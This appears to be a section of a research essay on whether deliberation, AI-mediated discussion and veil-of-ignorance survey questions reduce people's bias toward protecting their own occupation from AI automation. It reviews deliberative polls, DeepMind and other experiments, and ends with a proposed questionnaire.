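In each discussion, participants divided a budget among four priorities on one of six topics. One topic was how society should respond as AI takes over more work, and its priorities were economic growth, taxes on AI companies, a universal basic income, and labour laws that protect human work "even if the humans are worse than AI". Participants could therefore say how much they wanted to protect workers in general, but they could not ask for protection for their own occupation alone. This is closer to a single vote on all occupations than to a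 separate vote on each. It prevents people from exempting themselves, but we also can't tell from their answers whether they would like to.

The researchers matched participants to the US population by age, gender, race and political affiliation. They used occupation only when creating the simulated people for their earlier experiments. The interviews could fill this gap if agents asked participants what they do for a living and whether the policy would affect their job.

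Agents could also make self-interest more influential. In experiments with simulated people, agents got budgets closer to what their person wanted when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less or asked for specific amounts. In the version that used only Google's models, the final budget overlapped with a person's preferred budget by an average of 75% when that person had an agent and 69% when they didn't. Switching an agent from fully cooperative to fully uncooperative would raise the overlap by about 3 percentage points.

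This could help affected workers, because an accountant who stands to lose her income has more reason to make her agent stubborn than a client who would save $250. Unlike a vote, the discussion would partly reflect how much each person had at stake. But anyone can give an agent the same instructions, and a company that sells accounting software may be better at instructing one than an accountant. Anthis and colleagues warn that people who learn to instruct agents this way could gain undue influence, and 80% of participants were at least moderately worried about such manipulation.

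### Where a model's principles affect jobs

For the most part, none of this matters much for workers, because a public constitution governs how a model behaves and not which jobs companies automate. It can't substitute for labour law, since a hospital can replace its clerks without a model's approval, and if one model refuses to help, the hospital may find another that will.

Employers use AI models both to decide whether to replace staff and to carry out the replacement. A manager might ask a model which of her bookkeepers she could do without, then have it write the software that takes over their work and their dismissal letters. The model's principles affect whether it helps, whether it mentions AI's errors or the cost of severance, and whether it suggests keeping the bookkeepers and automating only their data entry.

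The public constitution gives conflicting guidance here. One principle favours the answer that is "as helpful to the user as possible", which suggests giving the manager her plan. Another favours the answer least likely to harm "the user or anyone else", which might count against the plan if losing a job is a harm. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model, but today's models may not handle them well. Bao and colleagues tested four models on 91 invented requests that involved conflicting aims, disagreement between groups or missing information, and judged that only 13.7% of the responses dealt with the problem properly.

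Helpfulness to the user also tends to favour whoever is asking. In the manager's conversation, it favours the employer, and the bookkeepers have no chance to reply. A bookkeeper can use the same AI to make a case for keeping her job, but only if she knows her employer is thinking of replacing her.

If developers responded by telling a model not to help replace workers, they would have to decide which workers to protect. A model that refused to help a publisher replace illustrators but readily helped it replace translators would apply the illustrator's exemption to every user. Rules against giving legal advice already come close to this, because they favour lawyers even if that is not their purpose.

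Companies still make these decisions. Anthropic trained a model on the public's principles as an experiment, but according to Beltoft and colleagues, the philosopher Amanda Askell is the main author of Claude's current constitution and draws on the knowledge of researchers who have worked with the model. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as one way the company gathers public feedback, and its own staff decide what to adopt. Both companies sell AI that can do other people's work, so they have their own stake in what their models tell the manager.

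## Does deliberation make people less partial to their own work?

People who vote on statements or rank a chatbot's answers rarely have to defend their choices to anyone. An accountant can vote against automating accounting without meeting the clients who pay her fees and vote for it. In a deliberative poll, they might have to explain their views to each other. Supporters of deliberative polling expect this to weaken narrow self-interest, but nobody appears to have tested whether it changes how people judge the automation of their own work.

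### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method and directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Between the two surveys, participants read arguments for and against each proposal, discuss the proposals in small groups, and question a panel of experts who disagree. If a control group answers both surveys without deliberating, researchers can tell how much opinions would have changed anyway.

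*Does Deliberation Increase Public‐Spiritedness?* (Wang, Fishkin and Luskin, 2020) traces the idea that deliberation makes citizens more willing to help the community at some cost to themselves back to Alexis de Tocqueville and John Stuart Mill. One argument for it is that people who want to persuade others need reasons they can accept. For example, an accountant's need for her salary gives clients little reason to keep paying her, so she has to look for a better reason, and may change her mind if she can't find one. She may also learn from the discussion that some clients can barely afford her fees.

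But looking for reasons can also make people more partial. Spamann's law students soon came to believe in the side they had to argue for. Participants in a deliberative poll are freer to change their minds, because nobody assigns them a side and they don't have to agree on a verdict. An accountant may still feel that she is there to defend accounting, especially if her group turns to her as the expert.

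### What polls on AI have asked

Meta and the Stanford lab have run several deliberative polls on AI, which they call Community Forums. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes one on chatbots, with 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States and a control group in each country. Participants discussed questions such as which sources chatbots should draw on and whether people should be allowed to use them for romantic relationships. After deliberating, they saw AI more positively, and the attitudes of AI users and non-users had moved closer together. Accountants and their clients might converge too, but they have more to disagree about than AI users and non-users do, because clients who use AI instead of an accountant reduce accountants' income.

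Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) broke down the results of that forum by gender, age, education and chatbot use, but not by occupation.

*A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held in October 2025 on the proposals in Colorado's AI law. It had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. One topic was AI's role in the workplace, but the law covers algorithms that make decisions about people, such as whom to hire, not AI that does their work. The samples were also too small to compare occupations. An occupation that makes up 1% of adults would have had about two members in the national sample and probably none in the Colorado sample.

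The Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025, which involved companies including Microsoft, Oracle and DoorDash, dealt more directly with automation. Its 503 participants in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that participants supported using agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for complex medical and financial ones. They became more open to these uses if the agent had to ask for final approval.

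These participants were thinking as users, who save time when an agent fills in a form, but someone else may earn a living by filling in forms. Their wish for caution in medicine and finance would protect doctors and accountants, though it probably reflects fear of serious mistakes. Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI* announced a second forum for 2026 with more companies and a wider scope, but no results from it appear to be public yet.

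Citizens' assemblies, in which a random sample usually meets for longer and writes recommendations together, have also discussed AI. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use it and approved 35 recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. They considered how AI could make county services more efficient, which could affect county employees' jobs. A random sample of 40 residents would include few, if any, of those employees. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a global citizens' assembly, where people from any one occupation would be an even smaller minority.

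### A forum that asked about people's own work

Meta's forum on AI glasses, also in November 2025, did ask about work. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) surveyed 319 Americans before and after they deliberated. Participants rated how valuable the glasses would be for developing skills in two kinds of job, and how far the glasses would improve their own ability to do things at work and in daily life. The table shows average ratings, from 0 to 10:

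| Use of AI glasses | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Developing skills in office-based roles | 5.43 | 6.02 |
| Developing skills in hands-on roles | 5.15 | 5.65 |
| Doing what I need to do in daily life | 4.54 | 4.95 |
| Doing what I need to do at work | 4.72 | 4.71 |
| Doing what I want to do at work | 4.38 | 4.53 |

Participants became more positive about the glasses in other people's jobs and in their own daily lives, but hardly changed their minds about their own work. Of the five changes, only the two for their own work were too small to distinguish from chance.

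Partiality is not the only possible explanation for why deliberation seemed to widen the gap between people's own work and everyone else's. People already know what their own job involves, so they learn less about it from a briefing. Learning a skill also differs from getting work done. Nearly a quarter of participants were 65 or older, so many had probably retired and had no job to think of. The glasses would help workers rather than replace them, so people had little reason to be defensive.

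Support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules for the glasses also rose, from 63% to 80%. This may not mean that workers were putting self-interest aside by leaving the choice to their employers, because the question combined workplaces with schools. Many participants were worried about students cheating, so they may have been thinking of rules for other people.

The forum had a control group that resembled the participants in age, gender, education and initial opinions. However, the lab's tables show only how the participants' opinions changed, not the control group's. The lab compared participants by gender, age, education and whether they lived in a city, but not by occupation.

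### Paying more for electricity in Texas

The best-known evidence that deliberation makes people less selfish comes from Texas. Between 1996 and 1998, eight electricity companies held deliberative polls because the state's regulator required them to consider their customers' preferences. *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes* (Luskin, Fishkin and Plane, 1999) reports that the share of participants willing to pay extra for more wind or solar power rose from 52% to 84%. Participants also attached more importance to prices that would let low-income customers meet their basic needs. In Houston, the share who wanted the company to use more renewable energy rose from 51% to 76%, according to UT Austin's *Houston residents show dramatic shift in opinion about future energy sources* (1998).

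Wang and colleagues analysed seven of these polls and concluded that deliberation had made participants more public-spirited. The questionnaires were confidential, so participants had less reason to give generous answers to impress their group.

The change may not have required generosity, though. Luskin and colleagues suspect that many participants learned that a couple of dollars a month could pay for a lot of renewable energy. Suppose a customer would gladly pay $3 a month for cleaner power but thinks it costs $20. She says no before the weekend and yes after learning that it costs $2, even though she values clean power and money the same as before. Participants also became more realistic about what renewable energy could do. In the first three polls, fewer of them gave it the highest priority after deliberating, but many more wanted it as part of the energy mix.

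The polls had no control group, but Luskin and colleagues argue that nothing else happened in those months that would have changed people's minds about electricity. They also point out that the results were similar across eight polls with different experts, which makes it unlikely that a few persuasive speakers caused them. Fewer than 10% of the people originally selected took part. Their initial views on policy differed little from those of people who were interviewed but stayed at home, which makes the low turnout less worrying.

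These results are hard to apply to automation, mainly because the sacrifice was so small. An extra $2 a month is $24 a year, while an accountant who loses a $60,000 salary loses 2,500 times as much. The customers also got something for their money, and all of them would pay. A more informative test would be how employees of a gas-fired power station vote after a weekend deliberating with people who want it replaced by wind farms.

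### Workers who deliberated about their own jobs

One deliberative poll did involve people with a direct stake in the outcome. For *What Do Workers Want?*, Scherer, Negrón and Schwartz (2025) recruited American workers in non-supervisory roles to discuss how employers monitor their staff. On March 17, 2024, 186 workers deliberated for seven and a half hours and questioned a workers' advocate, a lawyer who represents employers and an academic. The 170 who completed the final survey rated proposals from 0 to 10:

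| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Never let employers track employees' locations | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Let employers track people who are using company equipment | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Let employers check whether people are on company property, but not exactly where | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| Make employers say what they use employees' data for | 8.7 | 9.1 |
| Ban productivity monitoring that speeds up work if it harms mental health | 7.5 | 8.2 |

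Workers became less attached to a complete ban on location tracking and more willing to accept limited tracking, but they also became more supportive of rules that protect them. If we assumed that workers simply want as little monitoring as possible, their greater acceptance of tracking would look like a move against their own interest.

Their comments suggest that some had come to understand their own interests better. One remote worker warned that employers who couldn't monitor people at home would stop letting them work there. Others said that tracking could help rescuers find a delivery driver after an accident. Likewise, an accountant might be just as self-interested after a discussion but now accept AI for data entry, because she realises that a firm without it would lose its clients and then its staff.

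The poll's lack of a control group is a serious gap because workers' support for always letting employers monitor messages between colleagues also fell, though they had not discussed it. They may have applied what they learned about location tracking to messages, or their answers may have shifted for reasons unrelated to the discussion.

Everyone who deliberated was a worker. They heard from an employers' lawyer, but their small groups included no employers or customers. Accountants who discussed AI only with each other could likewise learn a lot about it without having to justify their fees to a client.

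### Whose reasons count

Deliberation may help some occupations more than others. In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders argues that groups listen most to people who speak calmly and in general terms, and that these people tend to have high status already. She cites research on American juries, in which men and people with more education or better jobs talked more and were more likely to become foremen. If she is right, groups will listen more to a lawyer who explains why courts need human advocates than to a cashier who says she can't pay her rent without her job, even if the cashier has more to lose. Friis and Riley found that the occupations the public already protects from automation tend to pay more, and deliberation could increase that protection.

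Sanders would give more room to testimony, in which people describe their own experience without having to show that it serves the common good. A cashier could tell the group what happened when her shop installed self-checkouts, and the others would have to consider it even if she proposed no general principle.

Organisers have tried to make discussions more equal. Stanford's online platform manages the queue of speakers, encourages quiet people to talk and intervenes when someone is rude. Over 90% of participants in the forum on AI glasses agreed that it gave everyone an opportunity to take part. Even when everyone has the same chance to speak, though, some people may be much more persuasive than others.

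Other supporters of deliberation don't think participants should have to set aside their own interests. In *The Place of Self-Interest and the Role of Power in Deliberative Democracy* (2010), Mansbridge, Bohman, Chambers and colleagues argue that people may say what they want for themselves, as long as they treat others' interests with equal respect and don't use threats to get their way. A group can't find a fair solution if it doesn't know what each person stands to lose. And if people are only allowed to talk about the common good, powerful people can present their own interests as everyone's.

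This would help the accountant who is too embarrassed to mention her salary and so leaves her group debating whether society needs human accountants. If she says that she would lose $60,000 a year, they can discuss compensation, which the households in the earlier example could pay out of what they saved.

Mansbridge and colleagues' view also implies that deliberation can succeed without making people less partial to their own work. An accountant could oppose automating accounting as strongly after the discussion as before it, yet still have helped the group find a plan that she and her clients both accept. A survey that measured only her own-work asymmetry would show no effect.

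### The Habermas Machine

AI can also mediate deliberation. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that the legitimacy of decisions depends on free and equal discussion.

Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements the group might agree on, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines these predicted rankings to choose which drafts to show. Members then rank those drafts and write criticisms of the winner, which the language model uses to write new versions. The group ranks the new versions to choose a final statement.

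The studies had 5,734 participants in total. When people compared the AI's statements with ones by human mediators, they preferred the AI's 56% of the time and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' views often moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative British sample.

They also measured how similar each statement was to what members had written, to see how the statements treated minorities. Successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position. So if four clients and an accountant discussed whether AI should do tax returns, her criticism might add a sentence about severance pay or about the errors she has seen. A yes-or-no vote would give her less, because the clients would win by four to one and nobody would record her reasons.

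The final choice would still depend on rankings, so the four clients could outvote the accountant if they preferred a statement without severance pay, however much she stood to lose. A group can also move closer to agreement because the accountant gives in or because the clients learn something from her, and a measure of agreement alone would not show which had happened.

Members write to the AI instead of talking to each other. Sanders worries that confident speakers have an advantage, and this should reduce it, but it also means that the accountant never has to face a client who can't afford her. Someone would also have to check that the AI represented her objection fairly. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern this kind of deliberation.

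### One accountant among three hundred

Random selection keeps interest groups from taking over a deliberative poll. Luskin and colleagues note that the Texas companies had earlier tried meetings similar to town halls, which mainly attracted well-informed people with a lot at stake. A public meeting about automating accounting would presumably attract mostly accountants. A random sample has the opposite problem, because it would include few of them.

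Suppose accountants make up 0.5% of adults. A sample of 319, the size of the forum on AI glasses, would include 1.6 accountants on average and would have a 20% chance of including none. If the participants discussed accounting in groups of ten, about 95% of the groups would have no accountant.

This makes it almost impossible to see whether deliberation changes accountants' minds. If the sample's only accountant raised her support for automating accounting from 50 to 70 out of 100, the score nurses gave it in the earlier example, her own-work asymmetry would disappear. But the sample's average would rise by only 20/319, or 0.06 points.

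She could have more effect by persuading others. If she persuaded the nine other people in her group to lower their ratings by 10 points each, the average would fall by 0.28 points. But the other 31 or so groups would not hear her unless her group put her question to the experts in front of everyone. Most participants would learn about accountants only from the briefing materials and the experts, so accountants would depend heavily on whoever chooses the materials and experts.

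### How to test it

Deliberation can change people's opinions and make them more willing to accept small sacrifices that benefit others, though better information may explain much of this. There is no direct evidence that deliberation makes people more willing to let AI take over their own work, or less eager to let it take over other people's.

A test would not have to be much larger than the existing forums. Researchers could recruit equal numbers of people from five occupations, such as accountants, nurses, illustrators, translators and bus drivers, and randomly assign half of each occupation to deliberate and the rest to a control group. Everyone would rate all five occupations from 0 to 100, before and after the deliberation. The researchers would then subtract each person's average rating of the other four occupations from that person's rating of their own. Because the occupations are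 equally represented, differences in how automatable they seem cancel out, and the average of these gaps is *g*, the measure of own-work asymmetry defined earlier.

The effect of deliberation would then be

(*g* after − *g* before, among people who deliberated) − (*g* after − *g* before, in the control group).

If *g* went from −15 to −6 among people who deliberated and from −15 to −13 in the control group, deliberation would have reduced the asymmetry by 9 − 2 = 7 points. If the change in each person's gap has a standard deviation of 30 points, the researchers would need about 250 people in each group, 50 from each occupation, to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of 7.5 points.

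The researchers should also look at whose ratings changed. If accountants came to rate accounting as their clients do, they may have become less partial, or they may have learned that AI is better than they thought. If clients came to rate it as accountants do, they probably learned something about the job. Placing accountants in only some of the groups would help to check this, because clients in the other groups should then change their ratings less.

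## Can better questions make answers less partial?

Changing a survey's questions is easier than bringing accountants and their clients together for a weekend. Survey designers can ask people to choose a rule before they know how it will affect them, to list the weaknesses of their own case, or to choose for everyone rather than just themselves. In experiments on other subjects, the first two methods have sometimes removed most of the difference between people with opposing interests. Nobody appears to have tried any of the three on people's views about automating their own work.

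### Two versions of the veil of ignorance

A person behind a *veil of ignorance* chooses a rule without knowing which of the people it affects she will be. An accountant behind the veil would decide whether AI should do accounting without knowing whether she will be an accountant or a client. She may still be selfish, but she can't favour accountants, because she may turn out to be a client.

In Harsanyi's version, she has an equal chance of being anyone. If *u*ᵢ is the welfare of person *i* and there are *N* people, she can expect

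(*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*.

This is the average, so she will choose the rule with the highest average welfare.

The philosopher John Rawls, who made the veil famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), hides more information. According to *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, the people behind his veil don't know their status, assets, abilities, education or psychological dispositions. They also have no probabilities to use. Rawls thought they would be cautious and choose the rule that makes the worst-off position as good as possible, a strategy called *maximin*.

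The two versions can disagree about a single occupation. Take the earlier town with 2,000 households and five accountants, and suppose that its poorest household has $20,000 a year to live on:

| | Poorest household | Each accountant | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants keep their work | $20,000 | $60,000 | – |
| AI takes over, no compensation | $20,250 | $0 | $100 |
| AI takes over, households make up the lost incomes | $20,100 | $60,000 | $100 |

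Behind Harsanyi's veil, a person has a 1 in 401 chance of losing $60,000 and a 400 in 401 chance of gaining $250. This is a good bet in dollars, even without compensation. But Harsanyi would count welfare, and losing a whole income probably hurts more per dollar than a small saving helps. He would reject the bet without compensation if a dollar mattered more than 1.67 times as much to the accountants as to the households.

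Rawls would reject the uncompensated version because it leaves someone with nothing, and accept the compensated one because the poorest household gains $100. But his maximin rule depends on where people end up, not on how much they lose. If the accountants could find other work for $30,000, the poorest household would be the worst off instead, and the rule would favour AI without compensation even though every accountant lost half her income.

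In the five-occupation model, someone with an equal chance of belonging to any occupation can expect (4 − *L*)/5 from automating accounting, which is +0.2 if *L* is 3 and −0.4 if *L* is 6. Harsanyi's veil therefore gives the right answer on a single proposal, while getting that answer in the model otherwise required a vote on the whole package. Maximin, by contrast, would block the proposal in both cases, like a veto, because the accountants would end up worst off.

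Rawls may not have wanted anyone to use his rule this way. He meant his principles for a society's basic institutions, and *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* notes that scholars disagree about whether private companies are among them.

Many people prefer a compromise between the two. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes an experiment by the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, in which participants ranked four rules for distributing income: raise the lowest income, raise the average, raise the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, and raise the average while limiting inequality. Participants practised with real money, and after they had chosen, a random draw put them in one of five income classes. Frohlich and colleagues found support for rules that combine a guaranteed minimum with a high average. In the town, such a rule could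 let AI take over accounting as long as the accountants kept a decent income.

### What the veil has done in experiments

*Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments, with 6,261 participants, that tested whether the veil changes moral judgements. Some participants first imagined they could be any of the people affected by a decision, and said what they would selfishly want. They then judged the ordinary version of the same case. In the simplest experiments, the control group judged only the ordinary version.

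In an experiment Huang described in Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020), participants chose where to send a real $200 donation, which could cure either one American or two Indians of blindness. Those behind the veil of ignorance were told they had a one in three chance of being the American and a two in three chance of being one of the Indians. They were more likely than the control group to give the money to the Indian charity.

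Another experiment described a self-driving car that could kill either its passenger or nine pedestrians. Participants behind the veil imagined a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger, which gave them an equal chance of being each person. A comparison group imagined a 9 in 10 chance of being the passenger. The first group was more favourable to cars that minimise deaths. Because both groups had to think about probabilities and other people's perspectives, this suggests that the difference came from impartiality rather than the arithmetic.

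Critics have objected that a 9 in 10 chance of being a pedestrian makes saving the pedestrians the selfish choice. Harsanyi would reply that his veil is supposed to work this way. But Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, report that people also favour minimising deaths when they see the case from both the passenger's and the pedestrians' side, and that they become more self-interested again when they see only one side.

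The choice of odds would matter a great deal in a survey on accounting. Someone with an equal chance of being any person in the town has a 1 in 401 chance of being an accountant. If the organisers instead told people they had an even chance of being an accountant or a client, each accountant's losses would count 400 times as much as a client's, and almost everyone would reject the AI.

### Old and young patients

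An experiment on scarce ventilators comes closest to measuring whether people judge the automation of their own work differently from that of other people's work, because it compared people with opposing interests. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) described a hospital with one ventilator left. A 65-year-old patient had arrived first and a 25-year-old moments later, and whichever one the doctor saved would live to 80. Some participants first imagined having an equal chance of being either patient. All participants then judged whether it was morally acceptable for the doctor to give the ventilator to the younger patient.

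After a first study with 414 participants, the researchers repeated it exactly with 1,256. The table shows the share in the second study who found it acceptable to save the younger patient:

| Participant's age | Control group | After the veil exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |

In the veil group, a 33-point gap between the youngest and oldest participants disappeared. But only 37 people aged 60 or over remained in that group, so the true share of people that age who would accept saving the younger patient could be anywhere from 46% to 76%. The table also leaves out people who failed a comprehension question, and more people failed in the veil group, which had a harder task. If we include them, 55% of the oldest participants in the veil group accepted saving the younger patient, and the age gap falls from 32 points to 8.

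The gap closed because older people moved towards younger people's view, but this doesn't show that the young had been impartial. The exercise favours the 25-year-old, who stands to gain 55 years compared with the older person's 15, so a selfish young person and an impartial one would give the same answer. If a similar exercise moved accountants towards their clients' view, we wouldn't know whether the clients had been impartial either.

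The experiment also shows why surveys should measure wishes and moral judgements separately. Behind the veil, 77% of participants said they would want the doctor to save the younger patient, but only 61% of the same people then called this morally acceptable.

### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) at the AI company DeepMind ran five studies in which 2,508 participants chose a rule for an AI assistant. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four whose other members were really bots. Some fields had many more trees than others. The assistant could either help the most disadvantaged members or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the best fields. Some participants knew which field was theirs when they chose, and others chose behind the veil,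 without knowing.

Participants behind the veil chose to help the worst-off more often than the control group in four of the five studies. Their odds of doing so were 9.3 times as high in the first study (239 participants), but only 2.6 and 2.2 times as high in the two largest (about 890 each). If half of the control group chose to help the worst-off, odds 2.6 times as high would mean that 72% of the veil group did.

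After the harvest, participants learned which new field they would get, then chose again. In the second study, some participants had benefited from choosing to help the worst-off but would now lose by it. Among them, 66% of the veil group kept their choice, compared with 30% of the control group. Among those who had first chosen the largest harvest and would no longer benefit from it, only 29% of the veil group and 33% of the control group kept their choice.

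People who chose to help the worst-off from behind the veil therefore often kept that choice after the veil was removed, but the comparison between 66% and 30% is imperfect. People in the control group already knew the rule would help them when they chose it, so more of them may have chosen it selfishly. The second choice was also hypothetical, so keeping the rule cost nobody any money.

Wording seems to matter too. The fifth study labelled the rules "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed the results of each rule only in charts. The veil then had no clear effect on the first choice, though with 235 participants the study could have missed a modest effect. Participants behind the veil still mentioned fairness more often than the control group when explaining their choice. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people's moral reasoning may have less effect on what they choose when the rules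 are not described in words. Alternatively, people may infer from the word "disadvantaged" which answer looks fair.

A more basic problem is that the veil doesn't settle which rule an impartial person should choose. It moved people towards saving the most lives in one set of experiments and towards helping the worst-off in the other. Harsanyi predicts that a selfish person with an equal chance of each field in the harvesting game would choose the largest harvest, but most participants behind the veil did not. In *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance* (2025), some clusters of participants preferred equality and others a larger total, and their attitudes to risk did not explain the difference.

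Asking people to state their moral views behind a veil of ignorance may push them further apart. In an experiment by the economist Michael Kurschilgen, doing so made people less selfish but more divided between ideals of fairness, according to UniDistance's *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile*. A veil question about accounting might reduce the gap between accountants and clients but create a new one between people who care most about the clients' total savings and those who care most about what happens to the accountants.

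Later experiments support the general finding that the veil changes judgements, but none is an exact replication of Huang, Greene and Bazerman's work by an independent team. *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno, Spoto and colleagues, 2023) tested Harsanyi's and Rawls's versions of the veil separately for self-driving cars. The veil affected people's judgements, but the effect seemed to depend on the order in which they received information. People were less willing to minimise deaths when they were personally involved.

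### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

People who already know their position can still look harder at the other side's arguments. In the bargaining experiment about a motorcycle accident, plaintiffs expected far higher awards than defendants did. Babcock and colleagues asked each student in a second group of 23 pairs to "list the weaknesses in your own case" before making guesses and bargaining.

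Of the pairs who had made a list, 96% settled, compared with 65% of those who had not. The average gap between the two sides' guesses was $4,676 among pairs with a list, too small to distinguish from zero, and $21,783 among the others. Pairs with a list also spent about half as much on legal fees.

The list may not explain all of the improvement. Plaintiffs also read in the same instruction that judges often award less than plaintiffs expect, while defendants read that judges often award more than defendants expect. Some students may have just adjusted their guesses accordingly. However, merely telling people about the bias had no effect in the team's earlier research. Those people expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

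Later research on whether teaching people about bias reduces it has had mixed results. In *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (Lu, Miazek and Bocian, 2025), participants learned that they had made nearly twice as many typing mistakes as another person. A third person then divided a £1 penalty between the two, sometimes unfairly in the participant's favour. Explaining the bias and telling participants to judge by norms such as fairness removed its effect on how moral they considered the third person. But education did not reduce the bias in a later study that used different stories. Asking people to justify their judgements did not reduce it either, in three studies with 2,239 participants.

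Bias may be harder to reduce in lawyers than in students. Disputing's *Cognitive errors in ligation*, a blog post, describes a study of people's goals in lawsuits, which found that considering what was wrong with their case did not make people more accurate. Mondaq's *Do lawyers experience unconscious bias in evaluating client positions* reports that a researcher named Jeklic similarly concluded that lawyers' bias towards their own side is hard to correct. An accountant who has defended her profession for twenty years may be more like these lawyers than like a student who has played a plaintiff for half an hour.

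Still, the exercise takes a few minutes and is useful even if nobody changes their rating. If an accountant writes that AI rarely forgets a deadline, and her client writes that he wouldn't notice if AI missed a deduction, organisers learn what each side concedes.

### Choosing for everyone

Organisers could also ask people what they would choose for the whole population. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) showed 51 people two constitutions for an AI, each with ten principles. An AI had drafted one from raters' choices between answers, and the other from those choices plus the raters' reasons and people's general statements about how AI should behave. Participants said which constitution they preferred for themselves, and then which for governing AI for the US population.

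| | Constitution based on reasons and values | Constitution based on choices alone | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| For me personally | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| For the US population | 40 | 10 | 1 |

The totals hardly changed when people chose for the country instead of for themselves, but their reasons did. The number who mentioned fairness rose from seven to 13, while mentions of tone fell from nine to five. Choosing for others may therefore have made people think about different things without changing their decision.

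With 51 participants, the margin of error on each 80% share is about 11 points. Participants also answered the two questions one after the other, and may have wanted to seem consistent. More importantly, neither constitution threatened anyone's job. In the research on self-driving cars, people's personal and public preferences differed when their own lives were at stake. An accountant might likewise give two different answers if one of the constitutions encouraged employers to replace her.

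Another 50 people rated six of the principles one at a time. They saw little difference between the two constitutions' principles, although the first group had strongly preferred one constitution as a whole. Organisers who ask only about individual principles may therefore miss what people think of the whole constitution, just as separate votes on occupations don't show what people think of the whole package.

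### Asking for one rule and a reason

People asked to choose for everyone can still judge each occupation separately. The illustrator from the earlier example could recommend that the whole country use AI for translation and humans for illustration. She would find this harder if she first had to choose one rule for both occupations.

A participant could write a rule that happens to favour her own work, such as "AI may replace people unless the work expresses an artist's vision." Organisers should therefore ask her to apply it to particular jobs, such as translating a novel and drawing diagrams for a washing machine manual. If her answers don't match her rule, she can change the rule, change an answer or explain the difference.

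Reasons also help organisers interpret ratings. Bell and colleagues give the example of a rater who saw two replies to a message full of nonsense words and preferred the longer one. She explained that the shorter reply sounded dismissive, though her choice alone would have suggested that she wanted more detail. An accountant who rates the automation of accounting at 30 out of 100 could be thinking of her salary, of mistakes she has seen or of clients who need reassurance. Organisers can compensate her for lost salary, test the AI for those mistakes and ask clients whether they need reassurance.

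### A short questionnaire

The survey below combines these methods. Every respondent reads that "AI takes over" means that AI does nearly all of an occupation's work, at the quality of an average worker and half the cost, and that the occupation's current workers lose their jobs. Respondents answer questions 2 to 6 for their own occupation and for three randomly chosen others.

| Question | What it is for |
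|---|---|
| 1. What is your occupation? | Telling insiders from outsiders |
| 2. Have you done this work, worked with people who do it, or paid for it? What do people who haven't done it get wrong? | Knowledge of the job |
| 3. What is the percent chance that AI takes over this work within ten years? | Forecast |
| 4. Thinking only of yourself, how much would you like AI to take it over? (0–100) | Wish |
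| 5. Thinking of everyone affected, how right would it be for AI to take it over? (0–100) | Moral judgement |
| 6. What is your main reason for your answer to question 5, and what is the best argument against it? | Reasons, and weaknesses of one's own case |
| 7. Choose or write one rule for when AI may take over people's work. It will apply to all four occupations. | One rule for everyone |
| 8. Which of the four would your rule let AI take over? | Consistency |

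With enough respondents, organisers can calculate *g*, the measure of own-work asymmetry, separately for questions 4 and 5. If *g* were −40 for wishes and −5 for moral judgements, most people would want to keep their work without claiming a special right to it. The same calculation for question 3 would show whether people thought their own work was safer than outsiders thought it was.

Question order could affect the answers, so half of the respondents should get questions 7 and 8 before the ratings. Organisers could also test the veil of ignorance by asking a random half of respondents, before question 7, to imagine that they have an equal chance of being any of the people affected. If the veil reduces partiality, these respondents' rules should depend less on their occupations than the other respondents' rules do.

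### How such questions can mislead

A veil should hide who people will be, but it can also hide relevant knowledge. If an accountant tries to forget that she is one, she may also set aside the errors she has seen AI make. Her clients have to imagine a job they don't know. In the five-occupation model, people who think accountants would lose 3 when they would lose 6 will approve automating accounting from behind the veil, however impartial they are. Organisers can reduce this problem by collecting answers to question 2, checking them where possible and showing them to everyone before asking for a rule.

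People may also give the answer that looks fair. Babcock and colleagues acknowledge that participants may take cues from researchers, and an accountant asked for the best argument against her view can easily guess which answer the organisers want. The choices in the ventilator study were hypothetical. The donation experiment is more convincing because it involved real money, though not the participants' income. Anonymous answers would reduce the wish to impress, and neutral wording would give fewer hints, although the study with "Principle A" suggests that very bare wording may also weaken the veil's effect.

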